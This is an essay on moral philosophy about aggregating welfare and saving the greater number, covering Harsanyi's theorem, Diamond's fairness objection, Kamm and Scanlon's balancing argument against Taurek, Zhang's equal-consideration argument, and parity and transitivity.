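Rawls's and Harsanyi's procedures both hide everyone's identity, so impartiality in that sense can't decide between them. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two were modelling different moral ideals, so it is a mistake to treat their disagreement as a technical one about decision theory. That seems right, but Harsanyi's complaint about absurd results still needs an answer.

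It may also be impossible for anyone to play the observer's part. Mongin and Pivato remark that Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. If she sets aside every preference of her own, it is unclear who is making the judgement.

### What the utilities measure

Even if every premise is true, the theorem shows that we should add utilities, while utilitarians want to add welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown these to be the same. The apple's utility of 0.6 came from comparing an apple with a gamble, so it may reflect Bob's attitude to risk as well as how good apples are for him. Mongin and Pivato give the example of someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. This person's utility must rise more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing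 and $500. But these utilities only describe the person's preference for the gamble, so they don't show that the second $500 would satisfy them more than the first.

Despite the objection, Harsanyi still has an important result. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, his theorem ties the right attitude to risk within one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. If a guaranteed welfare of 5 is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of 10 or 0, and the same neutrality towards risk holds at every level, then u is a straight line and ranking by total welfare is correct. If the guaranteed 5 is better, as it is when u is the square root, the theorem leads to prioritarianism.

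Prioritarians might try to avoid this link by being neutral towards risk for each individual and using square roots only for society. Mongin and Pivato describe a case in which this conflicts with the Pareto principle. Two people face a choice between two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. In the first, one person gets 81 and the other gets 9. In the second, one gets 64 and the other gets 25. Each person's expected amount is 45 in the first gamble and 44.5 in the second, so the first is better for both. But whichever way the coin lands, the square roots add up to 12 in the first and 13 in the second. The prioritarian must either choose the gamble with the worse prospects for everyone or accept that caution about risk is also right within a single life.

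Utilitarians can complete Harsanyi's argument with a premise called Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which says that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first, because it implies that no one is worse off for playing double or quits with their whole welfare. They defend it indirectly, arguing that the other premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. But they find this uniformity incredible, and someone who agrees could take it as a reason to doubt those premises.

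Greaves replies to Sen and Weymark by questioning whether there was a definite quantity for the utilities to match. Suppose a worker storing cubic packages asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until someone says whether "twice as big" refers to side length, area or volume. Greaves suggests, tentatively, that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before the 1940s. People could say that one life went better than another, but not exactly by how much. If so, Harsanyi was free to make the term precise by using utilities.

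A drawback of this reply is that the levels 9, 5 and 0 mean nothing until we choose a scale. If the right attitude to risk follows the square root of those numbers, the levels on Harsanyi's scale are 3, about 2.2 and 0. Adding these favours the equal outcome, so the utilitarian agrees with the prioritarian. Greaves's reply can therefore save the claim that we should add welfare without saving the verdict that (9, 9, 0) is better.

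Mongin and Pivato think Sen's argument shows only that utility might not measure welfare, and that his keener followers were wrong to conclude that it doesn't. Additional axioms could connect the two, and each set needs to be judged on its merits. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a richer framework and argued that this answers at least one of Sen's main objections. Even if no such axioms are convincing, Mongin and Pivato think a more general additive form survives, in which each person's utility is transformed before it is added. Under this form, trade-offs between some people still don't depend on how everyone else is doing.

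### A sure prize and a coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the overall ranking must satisfy expected utility theory. Al and Bob both want a prize that cannot be divided and is worth 1 to either of them. We can give it to Al or toss a coin for it. The total is 1 whoever gets the prize, so both options have an expected total of 1 and Harsanyi's formula ranks them equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

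Outcome Anonymity helps to produce this tie because it makes it equally good for Al or Bob to have the prize. If the coin lands on heads, Al gets the prize under both options, and if it lands on tails, the toss gives it to Bob, which is just as good. Mongin and Pivato point out that someone who accepts that these outcomes are equally good but prefers the toss must therefore reject both expected utility theory and the milder idea that two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands.

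Harsanyi replied that social decisions have to meet ordinary standards of rationality, and in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he called the axioms of expected utility theory inescapable for policy decisions. Sen answered that this begs the question, because we use examples like Diamond's to test whether the axioms belong among those standards.

Harsanyi also argued that the example leaves out an earlier lottery. An observer with an equal chance of being Al or Bob already has a one-half chance of winning if the prize goes to Al, and a coin toss would not improve it. Grant and colleagues, cited by Mongin and Pivato, reply that chances of being a particular person and chances of getting a particular outcome need not obey the same axioms. This reply seems fair, because Bob knows who he is, and an imaginary chance of having been Al gives him no chance of the prize.

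Another reply is to include unfairness in the description of the outcome. If Bob suffers a wrong when he loses without having had a chance, then giving the prize straight to Al produces a smaller total than the toss, and we can prefer the toss while still adding everything up. *Fairness and risk attitudes* partly supports this reply but raises the questions of how exactly to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction. The reply also requires us to know what is fair before we start adding, so we cannot use the sum to work that out.

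Diamond's intuition also has difficulties. In a case that Mongin and Pivato take from Adler and Sanchirico, one option gives Al 3 and Bob 1 for certain, while under the other a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 and which gets nothing. The toss gives each an expectation of 2, but it always leaves them more unequal than the certain option does. The total is 4 in every case. Anyone who departs from the sum for the sake of equality must first decide whether to equalise people's chances or their results.

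### The separateness of persons

Rawls also objected to the way utilitarians add up gains and losses across people. One person may sensibly accept a painful operation in return for years of good health, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this reasoning from a single individual to a whole society. But when Cait stays at 0 so that Al and Bob can each have 9, nothing compensates Cait. The objection applies especially to Harsanyi's observer, who treats three people's lives as three possible lives for one chooser. A two-in-three chance of 9 might be a better bet than a certain 5, but Cait never had that chance.

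Nagel, who was no utilitarian, did not find this objection decisive. Even if utilitarians extend a principle from one life to many, the objection does not explain what is wrong with adding across people. Someone can reach the same conclusion without the extension, by thinking that more of what is good is better than less. Compensation within a life has special importance only for people who already refuse to add goods and harms without restriction and who treat a single life as an exception. Utilitarians can also appeal to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, whose premises keep each person's scale separate and never treat the group as one individual. A critic who appeals to the separateness of persons still has to say which premise is false. The Pareto principle for prospects is a natural target, because it ignores how benefits are distributed across people once the outcome is settled.

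As Nagel reports, Parfit questioned the charge that utilitarians merge separate people into one giant person. He suggested that they might instead be dividing each person into a series of experiences, so that the boundary between two lives matters less because the unity within each life matters less. Nagel answers that a concern for distribution requires only a difference between two people having one experience each and one person having both, not a deep theory of personal identity. A theory of what makes someone the same person over time then settles how large the units of distribution are.

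## Must each person be able to break a tie?

Utilitarians would save Bob and Cait because two deaths add up to a greater loss than one. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon agree that the two should be saved, but they distrust adding up losses because it seems to imply that enough headaches could outweigh a life. Since the 1980s they have tried to show that the rescuer must save Bob and Cait simply because each person's life matters equally.

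Scanlon particularly needed such an argument. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he defended contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only individuals can object, and only for reasons of their own, such as the harm they would suffer. Headaches therefore can't outweigh a death, however many people have them, because nobody with a headache has as strong an objection as somebody who will die. But the theory also seems to leave Al tied with Bob and Cait, since neither of them has more to lose than he does.

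### The balancing argument

Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, explains the argument through three emergencies that differ only in who is in danger. The version below uses the names Al, Bob and Cait.

1. If only Al is in danger, the rescuer must save him.
2. If Bob is in danger somewhere else and the rescuer can't reach both, the rescuer may save either. Bob's claim has balanced Al's and turned a duty into a tie.
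3. Now Cait joins Bob. Suppose the rescuer may still save either side.
4. The rescuer is then free to decide exactly as if Cait were not there, so her presence has made no difference, although Al's and Bob's did.
5. Cait's life matters as much as theirs, so a principle that gives her presence no effect fails to treat her as an equal.
6. Bob's claim already balances Al's, so Cait's claim must break the tie. The rescuer must save Bob and Cait.

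The six steps do not include the claim that two deaths are worse than one. Kamm objected to a coin toss between the two sides because ignoring an additional person "seems to deny the equal significance of each person" (quoted by Walden (2014) in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*). Taurek said he would toss a coin, but Doggett (2014) argues in *What Would Taurek Do?* that Taurek never required anyone to do so and held only that the rescuer may save either group. The six steps are directed against that permission as well as the coin toss.

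Kamm describes balancing as a kind of pairing off. We match each person on one side with a person on the other, and anyone left unmatched helps to decide the matter. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, compares this to finding which of two collections is larger without counting either. A host can tell that there are more guests than chairs by asking everyone to sit down. Similarly, the rescuer can favour the larger group without working out a total for each side.

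### Otsuka's objection

Scanlon's theory allows only individuals to object, so we should be able to find one whose objection to saving Al is stronger than Al's objection to being left. But Bob's and Cait's objections are each just as strong as Al's. If Bob were safe at home, Cait would only tie with Al. She wins when Bob is beside her, although her loss is the same in both cases.

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, concluded that the argument tacitly relies on the adding it was supposed to avoid. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, quotes the objection that Cait's claim succeeds only through the difference she and Bob make "together or in combination rather than one by one", which makes it an appeal on behalf of a group. Brooks agrees, and thinks the objection weakens Scanlon's claim to offer a clear alternative to utilitarianism.

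Rahul Kumar replied in 2001 that no one is making a combined claim. As Brooks reports the reply, Bob is lucky to be in the same place as Cait, and this natural pooling of claims does not wrong Al as long as each claim is valid and equal to his. On Kumar's picture, Al's and Bob's claims neutralise each other, which leaves Cait's. Otsuka (2006), in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, returned to the difficulty of justifying a duty to save the greater number, and also criticised this picture. Steuwer explains that if equal claims neutralised each other, a rescuer who could reach either Al or Bob would not have to save anyone. Everyone in the debate thinks that the rescuer must save one of them, so both claims must keep some force.

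But if Al's claim still has force after balancing Bob's, we need to know why it can't balance Cait's as well. Kamm and Kumar assume that a claim can balance only one equal rival. On Taurek's view, it can balance any number of them. Steuwer answers that Al may insist that the rescuer consider his claim fairly, but not that it weigh more than a single claim like it. Taurek could accept this and still deny that Al is asking for extra weight, because Bob's and Cait's claims could each balance any number of others too.

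Despite this objection, Otsuka is not a follower of Taurek. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka argues that anyone who insists on comparing claims one by one will rank the options in a circle. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and there are three pills. For three of them, a single pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. The fourth person regains one limb with each pill. Suppose we plan to give one pill to each of the three. Redirecting a pill to the fourth person deprives someone of two limbs and restores only one, so each redirection makes the plan worse. Yet if we redirect all three, the plan is better than the original, because the fourth person regains three limbs and each of the others would have regained only two. Each way of sharing out the pills is therefore worse than some other way. Otsuka notes that this threatens Scanlon's position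 as well as the sceptic's. A defender of balancing therefore has good reason to give up the strict one-by-one standard, and Scanlon has now done so.

### Scanlon's revised argument

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) accepts Otsuka's criticism. Cait has a personal reason to object to a principle that lets the rescuer save Al, because she will die, but Al has an equally strong reason to favor it. Scanlon now treats her complaint that her presence made no difference as a sign that he had misapplied his own theory, not as a further personal reason. He had compared each person's reason with only the strongest single reason against it, although the theory requires us to consider the reasons of everyone affected.

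The revised argument adds up reasons within one person's deliberation. Al must ask whether he can reasonably reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save Bob and Cait. Bob's wish to live is a reason for Al not to reject it, and so is Cait's. Scanlon points out that one person's reasons commonly add up. A father deciding whether to work late has more reason to go home if both his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practise than if only one of them wants him there. Bob's wish to live balances Al's reason for rejecting the principle, and Cait's remains as a further reason not to reject it, so Al can't reasonably reject it.

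This avoids treating Bob and Cait as a single claimant, but it is less clear that it would persuade Taurek. The father cares about his wife and daughter, so pleasing both of them gives him more of what he wants. Taurek doubts that the deaths of two strangers have to add up in a similar way for someone choosing between them and a third stranger. If they don't add up for the rescuer, it is hard to see why they should for Al. Scanlon admits he has no general explanation of how several opposing reasons can make one person's reason insufficient, and relies here on the reasons being of the same kind and strength.

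The conclusion about Al is also too weak for Kamm and Scanlon. It shows that the rescuer may save Bob and Cait, which Taurek never denied. To show that the rescuer *must* save them, Kamm and Scanlon need someone in the larger group who can reject a principle that permits saving Al. If that person is Cait, her objection is only as strong as Al's, so it is decisive only if Bob's has already cancelled Al's.

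### Equality and the power to break ties

Muñoz thinks the balancing argument conflates two of May's conditions, Anonymity and Responsiveness. Majority rule satisfies both, but unanimity rule satisfies only Anonymity, because adding one person to a side need not break a tie. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument accurately describe this failure of Responsiveness, but step 5 also treats it as a failure of equality.

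In her earliest version, quoted by Muñoz, Kamm says that we have not counted a person's preference unless it makes a difference to how we decide. As a general requirement, this would rule out her own view. In an example from Muñoz, David is alone in the north, Elise is in the south with 50 other people, and a rescue mission can reach only one of the two places. If we count lives, the mission goes south, by 51 to 1. If Elise were in the north with David, the count would be 50 to 2 and the mission would still go south. Elise's location, and so her preference, makes no difference to where the rescuers must go, yet nobody infers that majority rule denies her equal significance.

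Kamm must therefore mean that a person should make a difference when the others are evenly balanced, which is Responsiveness. (A newcomer like Cait fits this condition if we think of her as safe on shore with nothing at stake, then acquiring a preference when she falls into danger.) But once the demand applies only to ties, it needs a separate justification. We can no longer argue that a person who changes nothing has been ignored, because under majority rule no single person changes the result when the margin is large.

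David could even turn the complaint against Kamm. If he were safe, the mission would have to go south. Under majority rule, it still has to go south when he is in danger, because 51 people are there, so the danger to his life has no effect on the destination. Under unanimity rule, that danger has a large effect, because it frees the rescuers to go north. If making no difference were enough to show that a principle denied someone's significance, Parfit's principle would deny David's.

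Muñoz makes the related point that responsive rules give voters more power to break ties, while unanimity rule gives them more power to make ties. It isn't obvious why the power to break ties should matter more. If four voters all favour the beach, any one of them can create a tie under unanimity rule by switching to the Alps, but under majority rule the beach would still win by three to one. If the four are evenly divided, any of them can break the tie under majority rule and none can under unanimity rule.

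The remark needs some care, because any switch that makes a tie would break it if reversed. Four people can divide between two options in 16 ways. Under majority rule, each person could break a tie in six of these and make one in another six. Under unanimity rule, each could break a tie in two and make one in another two. So majority rule gives people more opportunities of both kinds. Unanimity rule is special in that any voter can undo *any* defeat, just as any voter can break any tie under majority rule. Someone might prefer majority rule for the extra opportunities to affect the result, but all four people have the same number under either rule, so this isn't a reason of equality. Muñoz finds Responsiveness plausible, as many people will, but argues that no one has derived it from the idea that each person counts for one.

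### What difference does Cait make?

Doggett challenges an earlier step in the balancing argument, the claim that Cait makes no difference on Taurek's view. Once she is in danger, the rescuer may save her, and must do so if they save Bob. She also has the same effect as Bob, because if he were absent, her presence would still give the rescuer a choice between the two sides.

Cait changes who gets into the boat without changing where it may go. Doggett points out that, on Kamm and Scanlon's view, the same is true of Diane, a further person who joins Bob and Cait. The rescuer already had to go to their island, so Diane changes only whom the rescuer must pick up there. Yet no one thinks that a principle of saving the many ignores her, which counts against dismissing Cait's effect as the wrong kind of difference.

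Doggett accepts that making *some* difference isn't enough. A principle that required the rescuer to save either Al or Bob but give Cait only a cookie would let her presence make a difference and still be grossly unfair to her. People in the same situation must make the same kind of difference. Taurek's principle passes this test, since the rescuer may choose to save any of the three and must then also save anyone who can be saved along with that person. Kamm and Scanlon can't reject the principle on the ground that Cait *ought* to create a duty to save the larger group, because that is the conclusion of the balancing argument.

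Even if Cait should affect which side gets help, majority rule isn't the only way to let her do so. In a people lottery, her arrival raises the chance for Bob's side from 1/2 to 2/3. Walden's example has three people on one island and two on another, which gives chances of 3/5 and 2/5. The table compares Cait's arrival with Elise's move.

| Rule | Cait joins Bob against Al | Elise moves from south to north |
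|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A tie becomes a duty to save Bob and Cait | The mission must go south before and after |
| Unanimity rule | The rescuer may save either side before and after | The mission may go either way before and after |
| Group lottery | Bob's side has a 1/2 chance before and after | The north has a 1/2 chance before and after |
| People lottery | The chance for Bob's side rises from 1/2 to 2/3 | The chance for the north rises from 1/52 to 2/52 |

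The people lottery is the only one of the four that responds in both cases. If equal significance means that each person's presence must always affect which side the rescuers help, the argument supports the lottery better than saving the many. Kamm's complaint does count against a coin toss between the groups (a group lottery), because the odds stay the same however many people join one side.

Scanlon anticipated this difficulty and grants, in a passage that Doggett quotes, that a weighted lottery recognises the value of saving each person. But he thinks that once we have fully taken that value into account, there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by drawing lots. This may be right if Cait's claim gives the rescuer a decisive reason to go to her side. The requirement that she make a difference doesn't show that it does, since giving her side a better chance also makes a difference.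 Steuwer concludes that balancing needs another justification, and defends it as part of a wider theory of when some people's claims may defeat others'.

Kamm and Scanlon's argument still offers a coherent way to favour the larger group without calculating a total. Someone who already finds it obvious that one more person should break a tie can use it to explain the duty to save Bob and Cait. But it gives Taurek no reason based on equality alone to give up his view.

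### Zhang's argument from equal consideration

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also thinks the tie-breaking argument fails, partly because a weighted lottery would satisfy it. Zhang adds that the argument can't explain why people in a group seem to have a stronger complaint as the group grows. If Cait's claim merely breaks a tie, its role is the same whether the rescuer leaves two people to die or a billion.

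Zhang keeps Scanlon's restriction that only individuals can complain, but changes what they can complain about. Suppose we would spend a certain amount to save Al's life, but only half as much to save Bob's in the same circumstances. Bob can object that we take his life less seriously, since we would give up less for it. Zhang generalizes this into the principle that when two people's interests are equally weighty, and there is a reason of a certain strength to give up something for one of them, there must be a stronger reason to give up something *less* valuable for the other.

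Now suppose the rescuer saves Al. The rescuer then treats Al's life as important enough to justify forgoing the rescue of two people. Bob's life is just as important, so saving him must also justify forgoing two rescues. But saving Bob would require the rescuer to forgo only one, Al's. If one rescue is worth less than two, the rescuer has a stronger reason to save Bob than to save Al. Bob can therefore ask why the rescuer gave up two people for Al but would not give up one for him, and Cait can ask the same.

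The complaint becomes stronger as the group grows, because the rescuer gives up more for Al. It also explains who is wronged if the rescuer saves the smaller group, a question the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had raised about rescue cases. Zhang's answer is that everyone in the larger group is wronged. According to Zhang, a lottery would not address the complaint, since we should act on the stronger reason once we have identified it. If we could save either one person's life or another person's arm, nobody would suggest drawing lots, even weighted ones.

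Zhang uses a total, the combined value of saving Bob and Cait, but treats it as background to a complaint that each of them makes individually. He uses the Grand Canyon as an analogy. Its beauty is valuable apart from any particular visitor, yet someone who wants to admire it has a personal reason to object if we turn it into a rubbish dump. So a personal reason can depend on a value that isn't personal. This is a fair answer to the charge that Bob and Cait must be complaining as a group, though each complaint depends on the other person being there.

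Zhang argues that some interests lose all their force in certain situations, which keeps headaches out of the total. A collector who needs money for a rare stamp has not even a weak reason to hasten an uncle's death for the inheritance. Similarly, a minor headache gives us no reason to let someone die, so people with headaches can't demand equal consideration in a choice between relieving them and saving a life. But paraplegia is serious enough to count against a death, and Zhang holds that what we give up for each person should be in proportion to what that person has at stake. Saving one life would violate this requirement if it meant letting enough people become paralysed.

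All of this assumes that saving Bob and Cait is more valuable than saving Al. Without that assumption, the rescuer who saves Al has not made a greater sacrifice than the one who saves Bob, and Bob's comparison fails. Taurek rejects the assumption. He can agree that losing both Bob and Cait is worse than losing Bob alone, because it is worse for Cait and better for no one. But he denies that losing the two of them is worse than losing Al. A rescuer who shares this view can consistently tell Bob, "I would have given up two people for you as well."

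Zhang openly assumes that two deaths are worse than one, and denies only that the total by itself determines what we should do. Muñoz therefore suggests not reading the argument as directed at Taurek. It is most useful to people who already believe that more deaths are worse but want to know how any one person in the larger group could complain about being left there. Taurek disputes the claim that two people's deaths are worse than a third person's, and a principle about giving equal interests equal consideration doesn't establish that claim.

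## If lives are equally valuable, is it better to save more of them?

Kamm argues for a claim that Zhang takes for granted, that losing Bob and Cait is worse than losing Al. Philosophers call this the aggregation argument, a slightly misleading name because its defenders hope to show that numbers count without adding one person's loss to another's. Muñoz reports that Brook and Schwimmer first published it in 1981, as an objection to their own position. Kamm, who credits much of it to David Wasserman, set it out in 1993.

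### From Bob to Al in three steps

Suppose a person's welfare is 10 if they survive and 0 if they die. The table adds an option that nobody would recommend, saving Bob while leaving Cait behind, because the argument uses it as an intermediate step.

| Person | Al survives | Only Bob survives | Bob and Cait survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cait | 0 | 0 | 10 |

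1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob. It is better for Cait and just as good for the other two, so this follows from the Pareto principle.
2. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al. Both columns contain one 10 and two 0s, so this follows from Outcome Anonymity.
3. If two options are equally good, whatever is better than one of them is better than the other. Saving Bob and Cait is therefore better than saving Al.

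Kamm calls the principle in the third step Substitution of Equivalents. It seems hard to deny. If Fred and Gina are the same height and Helen is taller than Fred, she must be taller than Gina too.

In the first step, Cait gains and nobody loses. In the second, Bob's gain matches Al's loss. No step involves weighing a combined loss against Al's. The philosopher Iwao Hirose, whom Muñoz quotes, presents these steps as an argument from the equal importance of each person's good to saving the greater number.

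The argument establishes much less than Harsanyi's theorem, which yields a weighted sum. A ranking that compares outcomes by their best-off person, and turns to the next best-off only to settle ties, satisfies all three principles. It puts two people at 10 above one person at 10, but if Bob and Cait would each reach only 9, it puts Al at 10 above both of them. Someone could therefore accept every step of the argument and still deny that two slightly smaller benefits outweigh a larger one. The argument also shows only which outcome is better, so a duty to save Bob and Cait needs the further premise that the rescuer must choose the better outcome.

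### Swapping names and comparing columns

The second step requires Outcome Anonymity, which is stronger than the Anonymity of voting theory. Anonymity only requires that if we swap the names Al and Bob in the left-hand column of the table, the three columns of numbers keep the same ranking, whatever that is. Outcome Anonymity also settles part of the ranking, by requiring the first two columns to be equally good.

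*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) specifies that people exchange only their preferences, so a wish that Al live has the same weight whether Al or Bob holds it. We can accept this requirement about whose wishes count without judging that Al's survival and Bob's are equally good.

Suppose we rank one column above another only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Renaming people never changes the result, so this ranking treats everyone alike. But it doesn't make the first two columns equally good, since one is better for Al and the other for Bob. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) uses this ranking to motivate a weaker axiom of impartiality, which requires only that the ranking of two outcomes stay the same when we rearrange people the same way in both.

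With infinitely many people, Outcome Anonymity can contradict the Pareto principle. Suppose there is an endless row of people numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, in which everyone from 1 upwards has a good life and everyone else has a bad one. If each person instead had the life of their neighbour on the right, person 0 would gain a good life and nobody would lose one, so the new outcome would be better according to the Pareto principle. But it would contain the same lives, only rearranged, so the two outcomes would be equally good according to Outcome Anonymity. Rescues involve finite groups, so the example doesn't refute Kamm's second step, but it does make it harder to treat Outcome Anonymity as part of what impartiality means.

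### Lives on a par

Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the second step. Al's death is no worse than Bob's, but one is a loss to Al and the other a loss to Bob, and saving one does nothing to make up for losing the other. Al's survival and Bob's may therefore be on a par. Ruth Chang introduced this relation for two things that we can compare even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Others call similar cases "incommensurable", a word that Hájek and Rabinowicz define more broadly, to cover any two things that are not equally good and neither of which is better.

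*The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz 2022) uses a choice of drinks to show how parity differs from equality. The coffee is smooth, the tea is fresh, and neither is better overall. The same coffee at a slightly nicer temperature would be better than the original. If the original coffee and the tea were exactly equal, the improved coffee would have to be better than the tea. Many people think it need not be, because the tea still has its own advantages.

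Saving both Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, just as the coffee is better at a nicer temperature. But if saving Bob and saving Al are only on a par, saving Bob and Cait doesn't have to be better than saving Al.

Hájek and Rabinowicz model comparisons of value by asking which orders of preference are permissible. Applied to the rescue, their approach shows that Taurek's position is coherent. Suppose a rescuer may reasonably have any of these preferences:

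- Al first, then Bob and Cait, then only Bob.
- Bob and Cait first, then Al, then only Bob.
- Bob and Cait first, then only Bob, then Al.

All three orders rank saving Bob and Cait above saving only Bob, so saving both is better. The orders differ on whether saving Al ranks above or below each of these options, so saving Al is neither better nor worse than either.

Fish (2018), in *Against Anonymous Pareto*, argues against a principle that combines Kamm's first two steps. On this principle, one outcome is better than another if it is a Pareto improvement on that other outcome or on any rearrangement of it. Fish suggests that our reasons for accepting the ordinary Pareto principle count against this extension. An ordinary Pareto improvement is attractive because it leaves nobody worse off, whereas Al dies if the rescuer saves Bob and Cait instead of him. Fish adds that counting people's good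 equally does not imply that whatever is better than helping one person is also better than helping another.

Dougherty (2013), in *Rational Numbers*, tries to reach Kamm's conclusion without claims about which outcome is better. He argues that morality requires us to want each stranger's survival for its own sake, and that rationality requires us to achieve as many such ends as we can. Muñoz thinks the same reply works here, because a rescuer can equally want Al, Bob and Cait each to survive without having to treat their survival as interchangeable.

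Kamm points out that parity sometimes works like equality. Saving Ian's finger is on a par with saving Japa's, yet saving Karl's life is better than either. So parity alone doesn't prove that Bob and Cait don't outweigh Al. But the example helps Kamm only if Cait's life counts as decisively against Al's life as Karl's life does against a finger, which Taurek denies.

Philosophers other than Taurek's defenders also need parity. Muñoz notes that Parfit came to think there are only imprecise truths about how strongly we should help one group of strangers rather than another. Kamm has written that calling different people's lives on a par seems to deny "that moral equals are substitutable".

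### What happens to transitivity

This reply forces Taurek to give up either completeness or transitivity. If Al's survival and Bob's are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so the ranking is incomplete. We could make it complete by counting options that are on a par as at least as good as each other. But then transitivity fails, because saving only Bob is at least as good as saving Al, and saving Al is at least as good as saving Bob and Cait, while saving only Bob is *not* at least as good as saving Bob and Cait.

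In *Sources of Transitivity* (2023), Muñoz remarks that almost every philosopher who discusses the transitivity of "better than" accepts it. Taurek can accept it too, because his view never implies that one rescue is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. Only ties are intransitive on his view, so one rescue can tie with a second, and the second with a third, without the first tying with the third.

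Otsuka's problem about limbs and pills did produce such a circle, but it involved harms of different sizes. Muñoz doubts that it applies to Taurek, because Otsuka assumes that a serious harm to one person is worse than a lesser harm to another, and Taurek rejects that. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman (2007), in *Pairwise Comparison and Numbers Skepticism*, call the threat to sceptics about numbers illusory, although they think Kamm's responses to it fail.

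Weyma Lübbe, Otsuka and others have suggested that Taurek can keep transitivity. If the rescuer saves only Bob, Cait dies needlessly, since there was room for her. If the rescuer saves Al, neither Bob nor Cait dies needlessly in this sense. So perhaps saving only Bob is worse than saving Al, and Kamm's second step is false for a simpler reason. Saving Al would then tie with saving Bob and Cait, and both would be better than saving only Bob.

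Lübbe's ranking is ingenious, but Muñoz raises serious difficulties for it. Suppose 100 people each need one per cent of a drug and another person needs all of it. On Lübbe's ranking, saving 99 of the hundred and wasting the last dose is worse than saving the one person, although it leaves two people dead instead of a hundred. Taurek would also ask for whom a needless death is worse, since Cait loses the same life whether or not the rescuer could have saved her.

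The escape also fails when every option compared involves a needless death. In another of Muñoz's cases, Aaron, Alex and Alice need a third of the drug each, while Betty and Boris need half each. If we save only Aaron, only Betty, or only Aaron and Alex, we waste enough of the drug to save someone else. A follower of Taurek can't rank these three options by the number of needless deaths, so saving Betty ties with saving Aaron and also with saving Aaron and Alex. But saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, so the problem returns.

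Muñoz suggests that transitivity is appealing because we think of a better outcome as containing more of a single quantity, goodness. If each outcome has one number, ranking outcomes by number is transitive. Taurek can instead give each outcome a separate score for each person. In the order Al, Bob, Cait, the scores are (1, 0, 0) for saving Al, (0, 1, 0) for saving only Bob, and (0, 1, 1) for saving Bob and Cait. One outcome is then better than another only if it scores higher for someone and lower for nobody.

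Replacing each number with a range, as if goodness were merely imprecise, would not give Taurek what he wants. Suppose one outcome is better than another when its whole range is higher. In the drug case, the range for Aaron and Alex lies above Aaron's, and the range for Betty and Boris lies above Betty's. If the top of Betty's range is at least as high as the top of Aaron's, then the range for Betty and Boris also lies wholly above Aaron's. If the top of Aaron's is higher, then the range for Aaron and Alex lies wholly above Betty's. Either way, two people outweigh a third. For Taurek, the ties come from the difference between people, and better measurement would not remove them.

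### Money pumps and a hundred lives

On his view, whether a choice is permissible also depends on which other options are available. If the rescuer can save only Al or only Bob, either choice is permissible. If the rescuer can also save both Bob and Cait, saving only Bob becomes wrong, but saving Al remains permissible. This violates a condition Sen studied, that adding options can't make just one of two permissible options wrong. Taurek can still accept a related condition that Muñoz finds more attractive, that removing options never makes a permissible choice wrong.

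Money-pump arguments try to show that people with defective preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. In the simplest case, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for each trade until they have what they started with but less money. Taurek's ranking is not cyclic, but it can lead to a similar, milder problem. Suppose a rescuer is on the way to Bob and Cait, and turns around to save Al, which is permissible because the options are on a par. The rescuer then gets a chance to turn back, but only in time to save Bob. If saving Al and saving Bob are also on a par, the rescuer may turn back. They will then have saved only Bob when they could have saved both Bob and Cait, and Cait's death will have benefited nobody.

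A rescuer could avoid this by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down, but their choice would then depend on past opportunities as well as on whom they can still save. Muñoz allows that money-pump arguments against parity might succeed, but notes that most of Taurek's opponents also reject transitivity or completeness somewhere. Many people think, for instance, that a passer-by may stay out of a burning building rather than risk death to save one child, and may also stay out rather than save two. Yet saving both children at the same risk is better than saving only one. A general argument for complete and transitive rankings would also count against this view.

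For Muñoz, the hardest part of Taurek's view to believe is the size of the differences it ignores. Enough improvements to the coffee would make it better than the tea, but on Taurek's view, no number of additional survivors makes a rescue better than saving one other person. Parity explains how a tie can survive a small improvement, but it gives no reason to think that this tie survives when the improvement is 99 more lives saved.

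On a moderate view, it is better to save one group when its total value exceeds the other's by some margin m. If each life counts as 1 and m is 10, two people don't outweigh one, but a hundred do. Muñoz calls the single fixed margin very crude. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, reports that John Sanders and Rob Lawlor have defended views of this general kind. Someone with such a view can use parity to resist Kamm's argument about Al, Bob and Cait and still send the rescuers to the hundred.

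### Caring who is who

Muñoz returned to Outcome Anonymity in *Impartiality, Anonymity, and Caring Who*, which the philosophy directory PhilPeople lists as a 2025 article in the journal *Free & Equal*. Philosophers often present the principle as a minimal requirement of impartiality. Muñoz argues that it also forbids caring who is who in a distribution of welfare.

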